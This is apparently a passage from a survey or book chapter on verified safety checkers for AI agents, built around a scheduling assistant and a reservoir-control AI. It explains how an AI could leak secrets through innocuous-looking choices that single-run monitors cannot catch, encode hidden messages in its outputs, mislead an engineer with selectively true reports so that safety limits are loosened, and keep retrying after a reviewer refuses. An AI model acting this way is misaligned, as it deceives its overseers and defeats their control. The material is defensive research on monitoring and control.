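The argument makes no assumption about how the monitor decides or how much of the run it sees. It also has a practical basis. An assistant that offers slot 11 every time, whatever is in the calendar, leaks nothing. On the day of the interview, though, it does exactly what the leaking assistant does, so a monitor that flags one of these runs has to flag the other.

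The theorem is also limited to monitors that never raise false alarms. It doesn't limit how many leaks a monitor can catch if its operator accepts a few false alarms. For example, if an assistant wrote in its reasoning that it had picked slot 11 to signal an interview, a monitor that read the reasoning would have good reason to stop it. But the theorem does rule out the certainty that people want from a verified checker.

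It also applies only where the assistant has some freedom, meaning that two possible runs can have the same public input and the same authorised view but different disclosures. Pandey and colleagues call this condition *residual-nondegenerate*. Without it, no system could break the rule. For the policy as a whole, both runs must also pass all the other checks.

The checker could prevent this by requiring the assistant to offer the earliest free slot, in fixed wording and at a fixed time. The free slots would then determine the whole email, and a checker that examines single runs could enforce this stricter rule exactly. But the assistant could no longer use its judgement, for instance to keep the user's mornings clear. Pandey and colleagues assume that useful assistants have more freedom than this.

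### Assistants that choose at random

A language model usually picks its words partly at random. An assistant that picks randomly between slots 10 and 11 breaks the rule as written, because two runs with the same free slots can end in different offers. But it leaks nothing if the odds of each pick don't depend on the reasons in the calendar. For such agents, Pandey and colleagues replace the rule with statistical independence, which requires that, given the public input and the authorised view, the probability of each disclosure does not depend on the hidden context.

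They prove that no monitor can decide this from one run if it sees only the public input, the authorised view and the disclosure. Suppose the monitor sees an offer of slot 11. The offer could have come from the coin-tossing assistant or from one that offers slot 11 only when there is an interview, so whatever the monitor decides will be wrong for one of them.

Comparing many runs helps but can't give certainty, because any finite sample could come from a safe agent or from one that leaks very slightly. Suppose an assistant offers slot 11 in 50 per cent of ordinary weeks and 60 per cent of interview weeks. An ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level needs about 385 runs of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 50 and 51 per cent, it needs about 39,000 of each. A leak that small carries information slowly, but it can still be useful. Lampson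 pointed out that a suitable code can send information reliably through a noisy channel however weak the effect, as long as it isn't zero.

### What the experiments found

Pandey and colleagues built AL-SYNTH, a program to find violations automatically using a logic solver and no language model. To find a leak, it runs two copies of a model of the system side by side. The solver then searches for a pair of runs in which every action passes its own check and the authorised views match, but the disclosures differ. For the scheduling assistant, the shortest pair has three actions in each run: collect the calendar data, aggregate it and report a slot.

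The solver's results matched an exhaustive search for all 72 combinations of eight kinds of violation and nine levels of monitoring. This shows that the program works as intended, but the models were small enough to search completely, so it doesn't show that the program would work on a real office system.

They then gave the leaking pair to nine language models acting as judges, using ten versions of the scenario and repeating each three times. When the judges saw one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in the leaking runs. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 harmless trials. All nine blocked an openly forbidden message to an outsider every time, so they weren't simply lenient. When they saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17.

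So the judges missed the leaks mostly because they saw only one run. But the reported test with two runs used only leaking pairs, so it doesn't measure how often the judges would flag harmless pairs.

Pandey and colleagues also surveyed six existing guardrails for AI agents. They credited each with the strongest monitoring that its published design supports, without running any of them. Asking a person to approve each tool call covered none of the eight kinds of violation. Fides and SAFEFLOW, which track confidential data through a run, each covered seven. None of the six compares runs, and none covered the scheduling leak.

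Another experiment tested a failure that a checker can catch by examining a single run. A live agent based on Qwen3-30B worked on a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but together they could exceed what the user had agreed to. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total stopped every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Gemma 4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard. These results support using checkers that keep a running total, but they have no bearing on the impossibility theorem.

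Finally, the researchers looked for violations by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It refused an injected instruction to forward information in all ten trials and stayed within a narrow consent limit in all ten others. In 80 trials of the scheduling task, its offers did not depend on the hidden reason. At 95 per cent confidence, the true leak rate in that task could still be as high as 3.7 per cent. For each set of ten trials, the true violation rate could be as high as 26 per cent.

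An earlier analysis of the scheduling trials mistakenly reported a significant hidden signal. The model had offered the same slots in both conditions, but the analysis program had counted a word that happened to appear more often in one of them. An auditor therefore has to decide which differences matter before looking for them. If the auditor leaves out something a recipient could read, such as the order of the slots, the audit will miss any leak through it.

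### Comparing runs

An operator can detect such leaks by comparing pairs of runs, but suitable pairs seldom occur by themselves. A week of 40 hourly slots has about 1.1 trillion possible patterns of free and busy time, so two real weeks will rarely match. The operator has to create the pairs by copying a calendar, changing one reason and running the assistant again with simulated tools. This at least doubles the computing needed for each case and covers only the secrets the operator thought of changing. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested.

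For ordinary software, a proof can compare all possible runs. Clarkson and Schneider show that a k-safety rule for one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. With two copies, the small reservoir's 44 states would become 1,936 pairs, which is still easy to check. Nobody can yet do this for a large neural network, so we can only compare samples of its runs. *PACE* (2026), a defence that checks agents' tool calls, accordingly calls probabilistic noninterference "the yardstick we measure against, not a property we claim".

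### Blocking every disclosure after a secret is read

A checker that examines one run at a time can prevent the leak if it is acceptable to block some harmless actions too. The rule "send nothing after reading sensitive data" is an ordinary safety property, and Schneider's two-state monitor enforces a rule of this kind. But the scheduling assistant has to read the calendar before it can propose a time, so under this rule it could never send a proposal.

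*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) rejects full noninterference for its system, Fides, for this reason. Fides labels data as secret or public and tracks the labels as the agent copies the data. This enforces *explicit secrecy*, which stops secret data from flowing directly into a public message but doesn't stop it from influencing which tool the agent calls, or when. According to Costa and colleagues, explicit secrecy combined with safety properties is enough to stop most practical attacks that plant instructions in documents, and with suitable policies Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo. A wrapped model could still leak a secret without copying it, by choosing a code based on which tools it calls and when.

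Labels can enforce more than this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for AI agents, with a machine-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference, including when agents write and run their own code. This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because label checks may also stop harmless programs.

### One run for each level of secrecy

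An operator can keep the secret from the run that writes the email instead of detecting the leak. Devriese and Piessens do this in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* by running a program once for each level of secrecy. The public run receives default values in place of secret inputs, while the secret run receives all inputs. Only the public run's public outputs and the secret run's secret outputs take effect.

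For the scheduling assistant, one run would receive only a list of free slots and write the email. A second run could read the whole calendar and prepare private notes for the user. The email couldn't depend on the interview, because the run that wrote it would have no access to information about the interview. Trusted software would have to produce the list, since an AI that had read the whole calendar could hide a message in it.

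Devriese and Piessens prove that the method makes any program in their model language noninterfering, even one written to leak through its timing. A program that was already noninterfering behaves as before whenever it would normally finish. In their tests of browser code with two levels, running the two copies one after the other took at least about twice as long as a normal run in most cases. Running both at once took 2 to 25 per cent longer than a normal run, but used 50 to 100 per cent more memory.

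The assistant also becomes less helpful. A user might have liked it to avoid the hour after a stressful interview, but the run that writes the email can't take the interview into account. The assistant can't keep a memory that the runs share, either. Lampson observed that a confined program must not keep information between calls. If the private run saves a note about the interview and next week's public run reads it, the separation fails.

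Computing time rises quickly when many people have secrets to keep from one another. Algehed and Flanagan (2020) prove in *Transparent IFC Enforcement* that it must grow exponentially with the number of people for any method that treats the program as a black box and leaves already secure programs unchanged. If an assistant handles the calendars of ten people and any subset of them might be entitled to see a given message, there are 1,024 subsets, and with twenty people there are more than a million. An operator can reduce the number by grouping people who may see the same things, but the assistant then can't tailor a message to include what only one member of the group may know.

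## Influence on people through outputs the checker does not judge

The reservoir AI has no action for changing the limits its checker enforces, but the duty engineer can change them and reads the AI's reports.

Suppose the checker lets the valve stay closed only while the water is at or below level 88. From there the water can rise to 94 within the hour, which is the highest level from which the valve can still open in time. At the end of a dry August, the AI reports that the river has brought no more than 1 unit an hour for 60 days, and that the checker has forced it to release 400 units in that time. Both statements are true, but the AI doesn't mention that a higher limit would have saved only about 10 of those units, or that forecasters expect heavy rain on Thursday. The engineer raises the limit to 98. On Thursday the AI keeps the valve closed at level 98, the river brings 6 units in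 an hour, and 4 of them spill.

In this kind of failure, every action the wrapped model takes passes its check, but a person does something that the checker would have refused if the model had proposed it, or changes the checker so that it no longer refuses. The model's output must also have made the difference. For example, the engineer would have left the limit alone if the report had included the forecast. As with the leaks, a record of one run can't establish this, because it doesn't show what would have happened after a different report. Outputs other than reports can also influence people. An AI that offers a manager three suppliers and leaves out a fourth has influenced the choice without arguing for anything.

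### Persuasion, deception, selective truth and overreliance

*Persuasion* changes what people believe or choose by giving them reasons or appealing to their feelings, and it can be entirely honest. *Deception* here means stating something false so that people will believe it. *Selective truth* consists of true statements chosen to leave a false impression, as in the August report. Many definitions count it as deception, but it is a separate problem for a checker because none of the statements is false. *Overreliance* occurs when people stop checking an AI that is usually right and then act on its mistakes, which can happen without any attempt to influence them.

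| | Example at the reservoir | What a rule over typed actions can require | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The AI argues openly that farmers need the water more than the dam needs its margin | A limit on how often and how much the AI writes | Whether the argument is a good one |
| Deception | The AI writes that the level is 80 when it is 90 | A typed field for the level that must match the gauge | Whether claims in free text are true |
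| Selective truth | The AI reports the dry weeks and omits the forecast | A forecast in every report | Which other facts matter this week |
| Overreliance | The AI misjudges the risk, and the engineer no longer checks | A day's delay or a second signature before a limit changes | Whether anyone uses the delay to think |

Selectively reporting true information can influence even a reader who reasons perfectly. Suppose 30 per cent of weeks are dry enough for the higher limit, and the engineer raises the limit for a week only if that week is at least 50 per cent likely to be dry enough. Without a forecast, the engineer never raises it. With a perfect forecast, the engineer raises it in the 30 per cent of weeks when that is safe.

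Now suppose the AI must report its forecasts truthfully but may choose the forecasting method. It chooses one that labels every dry week and three in seven wet weeks as dry. The forecast is then "dry" in 60 per cent of weeks (30 + 70 × 3/7), and half of those weeks are dry. The engineer knows the method's error rates and raises the limit whenever the forecast is "dry", which is a mistake in 30 per cent of all weeks.

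This is a simple case of *Bayesian persuasion*, the theory of how to influence a rational decision-maker by choosing what information to produce. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used the theory to build environments for testing models. Frontier models were consistently persuasive, and their strategies matched the theory's predictions. Reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive.

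### People as an unmodelled actuator

An *actuator* is a part that carries out a control system's decisions, such as the motor on the valve. One argument against checkers is that people are actuators too, and that the world model leaves them out:

1. Useful work requires output that people act on.
2. A checker over typed actions doesn't judge what that output means.
3. Some of the people who read it can do things that the model may not.
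4. The output can change what those people do.

So the model can bring about effects that the checker would not let it cause directly.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the job. An AI that only operated the valve and wrote no reports would avoid most of the problem, although somebody would still read its logs and decide whether to keep using the AI. Nora Ammann accepts this restriction in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She writes that the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grid and supply chain management, and is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. She doesn't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify safety formally.

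The second premise is true of free text, and Moon and Varshney's theorem explicitly excludes the truth of such text. The premise is less true of reports made up of typed fields, since a checker can compare the fields with other records. An operator could have another language model judge the free text, but the assurance would then come from tests of that model rather than a proof.

The third premise depends on who has which powers. The engineer can raise the limit only because somebody designed the control panel to allow it.

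### How persuasive current models are

The fourth premise can be tested by experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiments so far, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

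One group of human persuaders had won a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The AI beat the tournament winners by 5.6 points and members of the public by 8.2. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

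Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what gave the AI its advantage. The AI normally replied almost at once with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, though those debaters still moved people by 9.7 points. Limiting the length of an AI's messages seems to reduce its influence to about that of a very good human advocate, which may still be more than an operator wants the reservoir AI to have.

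Other studies broadly agree that AI can influence people, but they disagree on whether it does so better than humans. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had 12,988 participants and found an average effect of 0.203 scale points for four AI models, compared with 0.135 for human advocates. However, the humans appeared in videos of 30 to 60 seconds, while the models could hold a conversation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons of AI and human messages and found a negligible difference (0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.048 to 0.093). The 2026 result is probably the better guide to what a wrapped model can do in conversation, because it comes from more recent models that could answer each person's objections.

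Most of this research measures opinions, but the reservoir's safety depends on what the engineer does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour in experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the effects on attitudes were not correlated with the effects on behaviour, so a test that measures only opinions could badly misjudge the risk.

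None of the participants was an engineer deciding about equipment they knew well. In Hackenburg's data, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the topic (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). An engineer also has more reason to be careful than someone answering a survey, but depends on the AI for much of the relevant information and may read its reports for years. The fourth premise seems true often enough that a designer shouldn't rely on it being false.

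### Allowing for every response

A world model can include people without predicting what they will do. It can treat the engineer, like the river, as able to do anything within a given set. This is called *nondeterminism*, and it requires no estimate of how likely each response is. The checker then permits an action only if the system stays safe for every response in that set. If the set includes everything the engineer might do, it is a sound overapproximation of the engineer, and no report can invalidate the proof, however persuasive it is.

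But the engineer might do almost anything. Suppose the engineer at the small 10-unit reservoir can take over the valve at any time and, like the AI, move it by one position an hour. The engineer might respond by closing the valve and keeping it closed. Even if the reservoir starts empty with the valve fully open, an inflow of 3 units an hour would then raise the level to 1, 3, 6, 9 and finally 12. The backward calculation therefore deletes all 44 states within five passes. The checker can't certify any valve movement or report, because its model includes an engineer who might flood the valley at any time.

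Forbidding reports wouldn't help, since the engineer could do this without having read one. To permit anything, the designer has to remove some responses from the set. One way is to claim that the engineer would never do certain things, but this is a claim about psychology, and a capable model may find circumstances in which it is false. Claims about large groups are easier to defend. A grid operator can put a reliable upper limit on the electricity demand of a million households, even though nobody can predict when one of them will boil a kettle. Ammann makes the same distinction when she excludes problems that depend on individuals whose behaviour doesn't average out.

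The other way is to restrict what people can do. If the control panel accepts no limit above 88, and manual valve movements pass through the same checker, every response left in the set is safe. The proof then holds even if the AI has completely convinced the engineer. But the engineer can no longer overrule the checker when it is wrong. For example, if someone is trapped in the channel below the dam, it might be right to close the valve and let the reservoir spill later.

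A common compromise is to require two people to agree before anyone can overrule the checker. This makes a bad decision less likely, but the two can still approve any action, so the guarantee no longer covers what happens after they agree to overrule the checker.

A critic commenting on Ammann's post asked how anyone could write a specification that rules out an AI exploiting human psychology. No one has shown how, and it is hard to see how a rule about the output alone could do it. The statement "The river has brought no more than 1 unit an hour for 60 days" informs an engineer who has read the forecast but misleads one who hasn't. To distinguish the two cases, the checker would need information about what the reader already believes and what they would decide after considering all the relevant facts.

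Ammann says the approach is meant for AI that people might not be able to interact with safely, partly because it could exploit their psychology. This makes the critic's question especially important. Ammann's position is consistent only if such an AI's output reaches people in some restricted form.

### Unique answers and limits on information

Ammann proposes a response to a related worry, that an AI could hide something dangerous inside a solution that passes verification. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would carry at most one bit of information.

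For example, suppose the small reservoir is at level 7 with the valve closed, and the engineer asks which valve movement is safe. The only correct answer is to open it by one position. The AI can't slant that answer or choose a version that appeals to this engineer. It could still encode a message in how long it takes to reply, so trusted software would need to release every answer a fixed time after the question.

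The limit restricts what the AI can choose, but it doesn't restrict the effects of the answer. If someone asks for the most persuasive case for a higher limit, and the question is precise enough to have a unique answer, proving that the answer is correct doesn't make it harmless. One bit can also cause harm if someone relies on it. Suppose the engineer asks every morning for proof of whether the dam will hold through the day, and is used to the AI occasionally declining. The AI can then decline on the one morning when the answer is no, without alarming the engineer.

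Few useful questions have only one acceptable answer. When there are several, the number of bits the AI can send by choosing among them is at most the base-2 logarithm of their number. A report with 20 free choices, each among 4 acceptable options, can carry 20 × 2 = 40 bits. The AI can therefore send whichever of about 1.1 trillion acceptable reports best suits its purpose. Some of this freedom is easy to remove. For example, the order of ten items can carry about 22 bits, but it carries none if software always sorts them. Removing other choices, such as which risks to discuss, would defeat the purpose of the report.

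Ammann suggests that when uniqueness is impractical, designers could limit the *entropy* of the AI's choice, which is the average amount of information it carries. A low average still allows a rare but harmful message. Suppose the AI sends a standard report 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise picks at random from the 1.1 trillion alternatives. The entropy is only about 0.05 bits per report, yet with daily reports the AI sends a full 40-bit message about once every three years. Limiting the number of acceptable reports avoids this problem.

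Nobody knows what the limit should be. Another commenter on the post suggested assuming that people are safe from any attack of fewer than N bits, with different values of N for a minute and for a year, but admitted that we don't know good values. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that any safe value is well below the number of bits in an ordinary conversation. The AI that wrote 51-word messages sent about six to each person and was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. By the usual estimate of about one bit per letter, each of those messages carried more than 200 bits.

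These proposals belong to an older debate about whether people could safely use a very powerful AI by keeping it in a "box", connected to the outside only by text, or by having it do nothing except answer questions. The usual objection was that somebody has to read the text and could be influenced by it. *That Alien Message*, an allegory from that debate, illustrates how much an intelligent mind can learn from very little input. In the story, humanity receives a message through flickering stars, and by the time about 4.2 million bits have arrived, physicists are inventing theories of the universe it might have come from. If a boxed AI could study its keepers in the same way, limiting its output wouldn't limit what it knew about them when it chose what to write.

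Steve Omohundro's comment on Ammann's post updates the question-answering proposal. He argues that an AI can solve any problem people want solved while accepting only formal problem statements and returning solutions with proofs. This improves on the original proposal because a program checks the answer before anyone has to trust it. But it doesn't help with questions that nobody can state formally, which probably include "What should the engineer know this week?"

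### Approval as part of the checker

Designers often handle actions that a rule can't judge by asking a person to approve them, which makes that person part of the checker. "No change of limit without the engineer's approval" is a safety property, and a checker can enforce it exactly. But the proof guarantees only that someone pressed the approve button. Whether the approval step prevents harm depends on how often people refuse harmful requests.

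Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, told them they were in a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

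An automated check, itself a fallible AI classifier, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6 per cent, so the human reviewer would have added almost nothing. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people might be more careful with their own files, but they would have to be far more careful to change the conclusion.

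Showing people an accurate description of the action may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every permission request described the action accurately in plain language.

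People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3 per cent of the seven extra ones. A second group, for whom a model handled routine actions and passed on the rest, allowed 46.1 per cent. A third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked, they allowed 66.8 per cent of the extra actions. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since hardly anyone would mind a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some people joined the third group after random assignment had ended, so the differences between groups are less certain than the high approval rates in all three.

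Fatigue is only part of the explanation, because Yan's third group received fewer requests than those who approved every action. The kind of decision also matters. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans its agent proposed, but 3 per cent of requests to approve single actions. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, although a harmful plan can still look reasonable.

Sometimes an approval request doesn't give the reviewer enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

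An agent may also keep pursuing the same result after a reviewer refuses a request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes a user who refused several requests, after which the agent continued with a different approach. The user couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. If a reviewer refuses a harmful request 90 per cent of the time, and the agent can ask in ten different ways, the probability that at least one request succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent (assuming that the decisions are independent). The checker should therefore record what the reviewer was trying to prevent and treat later attempts to reach the same result as already refused. This is hard when the reviewer can only approve or deny.

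### Showing the approver the real action

If the wrapped model describes an action for a person to approve, the person may approve a different action from the one described. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for AI agents that use a web browser. In one example, a button labelled "Save draft" transfers 5,000 to a stranger. An ordinary confirmation takes its wording from the button, so the user sees a request to save a draft.

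Their system has five parts:

- It marks which text came from the user and which came from the web page.
- Before any action that might be irreversible, trusted code reads the real recipient, amount and destination from the form that the browser is about to send.
- A card shows these details in the browser's own window, where the web page can't alter them, and its default answer is "deny".
- The card displays a warning if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or asked only for information.
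- When the browser sends the form, the system compares it with what the user approved and stops if the recipient or amount has changed.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card in 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks, with several language models. Attacks succeeded in 78 per cent of trials without confirmation, 72 per cent with ordinary confirmation and none with the card. The agents completed 78 per cent of legitimate tasks with the card and 80 per cent without confirmation, and the card caused no false blocks.

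No people took part in these tests. A simple program played the user and denied every action that carried a warning. The perfect score shows that the system warned about most of the attacks that reached the point of asking for approval, and that the final comparison caught the kind that no warning could, in which the page changed the recipient after the user had approved the right one. It doesn't show that people would act on the warnings. A checker could have blocked all of these actions automatically with the same result. A human approver adds something only when they know something the warning rule doesn't take into account, for example that an unfamiliar recipient is the user's new landlord.

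The card also can't help if someone has talked the user into giving the instruction. The recipient and the amount match what the user asked for, so the card correctly shows no warning. Similarly, a card reading "Raise the limit from 88 to 98" would describe the reservoir change exactly, and the engineer would approve it because the report has already made the change seem sensible.

A better card would show the consequences as well as the action. The checker already has a world model, so trusted software, rather than the AI, could calculate the worst case and write: "If the river brings 6 units, up to 4 could spill within an hour." This would give the engineer the most important fact missing from the report, apart from the forecast. But the same warning would appear for every such change in dry weeks, and after a few summers without a flood, the engineer might approve the change as readily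 as Anthropic's testers approved their fiftieth command.

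## Differences between the checked action and its real effect

A warning calculated by trusted software can still mislead a careful engineer, because the software relies on a gauge reading and a valve command and doesn't measure the water directly. If the gauge reads low or the valve jams, the warning is wrong, and so is every decision the checker makes from the same figures.

An approved action is safe in reality only if the world model *corresponds* to the reservoir. Every change that matters for safety must come from an action the checker approved or from something the model allows the environment to do. The real effect of an approved action must also be one of the outcomes the model lists for that action in the state the checker has recorded. Moon and Varshney prove this kind of correspondence between two descriptions of a program. Nobody can prove that a model corresponds to a physical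 dam, so engineers have to establish this by measurement, testing and inspection.

Correspondence can fail in four ways:

- *An effect passes through no checkpoint.* The people who wrote the action interface forgot a second valve, an old irrigation outlet on the same control network. It releases 6 units an hour into the channel that runs past the village. With the main valve releasing 2, the channel receives 8 units an hour and carries away 3. It is full after two hours and the village floods in the third, while the checker's records show a steady release of 2.
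- *An action does something other than its description.* The level is 90 with the valve closed, and the fallback starts to open it. The water should peak at 96, but the valve sticks for the first hour. If the river brings 6 units an hour, 2 units spill.
- *The checker's record of the state is false.* The gauge reads 10 units low. At a true level of 98 it shows 88, so the checker lets the valve stay closed. The river brings 6 units and 4 of them spill.
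- *Unverified code around the proof is faulty.* The checker approves closing the valve from its 4-unit to its 2-unit position. The driver, which is the program that passes commands to the motor, receives no confirmation and sends the command again an hour later. The valve closes completely, although the checker approved only one movement.

These failures can look alike from outside. A valve that stays shut may have jammed, or its driver may have lost the command. The cause matters because the repairs are different:

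| Failure | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten outlet | Disconnect it or put it behind the checker | Somebody has to find it first |
| Sticking valve | Allow for an hour's jam in the world model | The highest recoverable level with the valve closed falls from 94 to 88 |
| Wrong gauge | Add a second gauge of a different type | False blocks when the gauges disagree |
| Faulty driver | Test the driver thoroughly, or verify it too | Engineering time, and more work after every update |

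### Which actions reach a checkpoint

An inspector can walk round a dam and count its outlets. It is much harder to count the ways in which an AI agent can affect a computer. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can become an effect, and analyse which of them a control can check from eight different placements. (One of the eight is no control at all, for comparison.)

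A control can be a *gateway*, which stands between the agent and its tools and inspects the traffic. It can run inside the *harness*, the program that operates the language model and carries out its tool calls. Or it can run in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which programs have to go through to open files or network connections. The main results of the analysis are:

| Placement | Paths checked, out of 15 | What the control can inspect |
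|---|---|---|
| Basic gateway | 1 | The full content of tool calls that pass through it |
| Gateway for all tool traffic, with other network access blocked | 3 | The same |
| Harness's own permission system | 5 | The tool's name, its arguments and the session |
| Kernel | 13 | File names, network addresses and the history of processes |

The table leaves out paths where the result depends on how the operator connects the parts. Five paths escape every control placed outside the kernel, because their effects occur outside the tool calls those controls inspect. Combining a gateway with the harness's permissions gives the operator more information about the same actions but doesn't cover any of the five. Toyoda and colleagues classify FORGE and Fides, based on the systems' documentation, as controls inside the agent's own process. Controls placed there check five other paths, so the two systems'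 guarantees hold only if something else closes the rest.

Monitoring at the kernel covers the most paths but provides the least information about what an action means. If an agent asks a tool to transfer money, a gateway can read the recipient and the amount. The kernel records a network connection to some address, without the content, among records from unrelated programs. The gateway can therefore easily enforce a limit of 5,000 a day per recipient, which would be impossible using the kernel's record alone. The reservoir has the same trade-off. A current meter on every motor would detect any valve that moved, including the forgotten outlet, but it couldn't distinguish the AI's commands from a maintenance crew's.

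Toyoda and colleagues then tested real controls with a fixed set of 15 actions. They replayed the actions without a language model, so every run was the same, and compared each control's records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel. Before each run, the test program sent an action that the control had to refuse, and started the run only if the refusal worked. During the run, they counted a refusal only if the sensor recorded no trace of the action.

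The harness's permissions combined with a gateway checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, the kernel control that the researchers tested, allowed six actions, denied one and missed eight, including all seven tool calls. It checked far fewer actions than the analysis suggests for the kernel, because a kernel control checks only the events that its designers chose to intercept. But ActPlane did check seven of the eight actions that the permissions and gateway missed. Used together, they would have checked 14 of the 15, which supports the researchers' advice to combine controls at different layers.

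The tests confirmed only part of the analysis, since the 15 actions used just four of the 15 paths. The list of paths may also be incomplete, because the researchers drew it up in discussion with two language models and there is no proof that it covers every path. "Checked" means only that the control had an opportunity to apply its rule, whether or not the rule was good.

### Actions that go wrong without an error

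An action can pass its check and then do the wrong thing while reporting success. Althoubi (2026) calls this *silent failure* in *Look Before You Leap* and measures it by specifying the correct result of each action before anything runs. A trial is a success if the action produces that result. It is a clean failure if the action is refused or has no effect, because the agent can then try again. It is a silent failure if the action takes effect but produces a different result and nothing signals the error.

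Whether an error is silent depends largely on how the action is written. Althoubi expressed 640 edits to 224 program files in several formats. Some formats locate the change by line number, and others by quoting the surrounding code. The files then changed slightly before the edits arrived, as they might if a colleague were also working on them. After a shift of a single line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1 per cent of files. Edits that had to match quoted code exactly never failed silently, but only 17.6 per cent of them could still be applied when the file had changed.

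When the program accepted approximate matches, 97.7 per cent of edits succeeded and 2.3 per cent failed silently. Silent failures rose to 39.3 per cent for edits in several parts, because each part quoted less code and was easier to confuse with other code. Althoubi's own method requires a minimum amount of quoted code and refuses the edit when more than one place matches. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials.

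The valve commands at the reservoir have the same weakness as line numbers. The result of "open by one position" depends on where the valve is, and if the checker's record of the position is wrong, the error can't be detected from the command. "Move from 2 to 4" includes the expected starting position, so a motor controller with its own position sensor can refuse the command if the valve isn't at 2. This format also solves the problem with the faulty driver in the earlier example, because a repeated "move from 4 to 2" would have no effect once the valve was at 2. The drawback is an extra refusal whenever the sensor and the record disagree, which could be dangerous in a flood.

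Althoubi also tested a program that checks commands before an agent runs them in a terminal. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the valid ones. Two of its checks, for whether the command is well formed and whether the named program exists, caught half of the errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from comparing the command's options with an imperfect list taken from the tools' help pages. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only if it fails one of the two exact checks, and treating the options check as a warning after a small change that lowers its false alarm rate to 7 per cent. This is sensible for agents that make honest mistakes.

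Checking that a command is valid is much less useful against a model that is trying to get past the check. Althoubi assumes that the agent is not malicious and that whatever carries out the command does so faithfully. A command can be valid, name a real program and use only documented options, and still do something the user would never have wanted.

### Evidence about the state of the world

A checker also needs accurate information about the situation in which the action will take place. For the reservoir, this is a single gauge reading. A self-driving car needs to locate every vehicle and pedestrian around it, usually with large neural networks.

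Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that the guard's model of its surroundings is often the weakest part of a guarded system. Engineers can usually build a conventional, well-tested guard that checks a proposed action against this model. But if an unverified network builds the model and misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve driving through the place where the pedestrian is standing. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assuredly guarded* if its guards use no AI. Unlike most self-driving cars, a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can meet this standard, because ordinary navigation equipment can check its position.

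*Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues) describes the difficulty as a conflict between three requirements: a monitor should be simple enough to verify, prevent collisions, and intervene only when necessary. A simple monitor could prevent every collision by never letting the car move, or avoid unnecessary stops by never intervening, but doing both jobs well requires good perception, which makes the monitor too complicated to verify. In snow, for instance, a laser scanner picks up reflections from the flakes. A monitor that brakes when a fixed share of the reflections are close to the car will either stop for snow or miss a motorcycle that produces only a few reflections.

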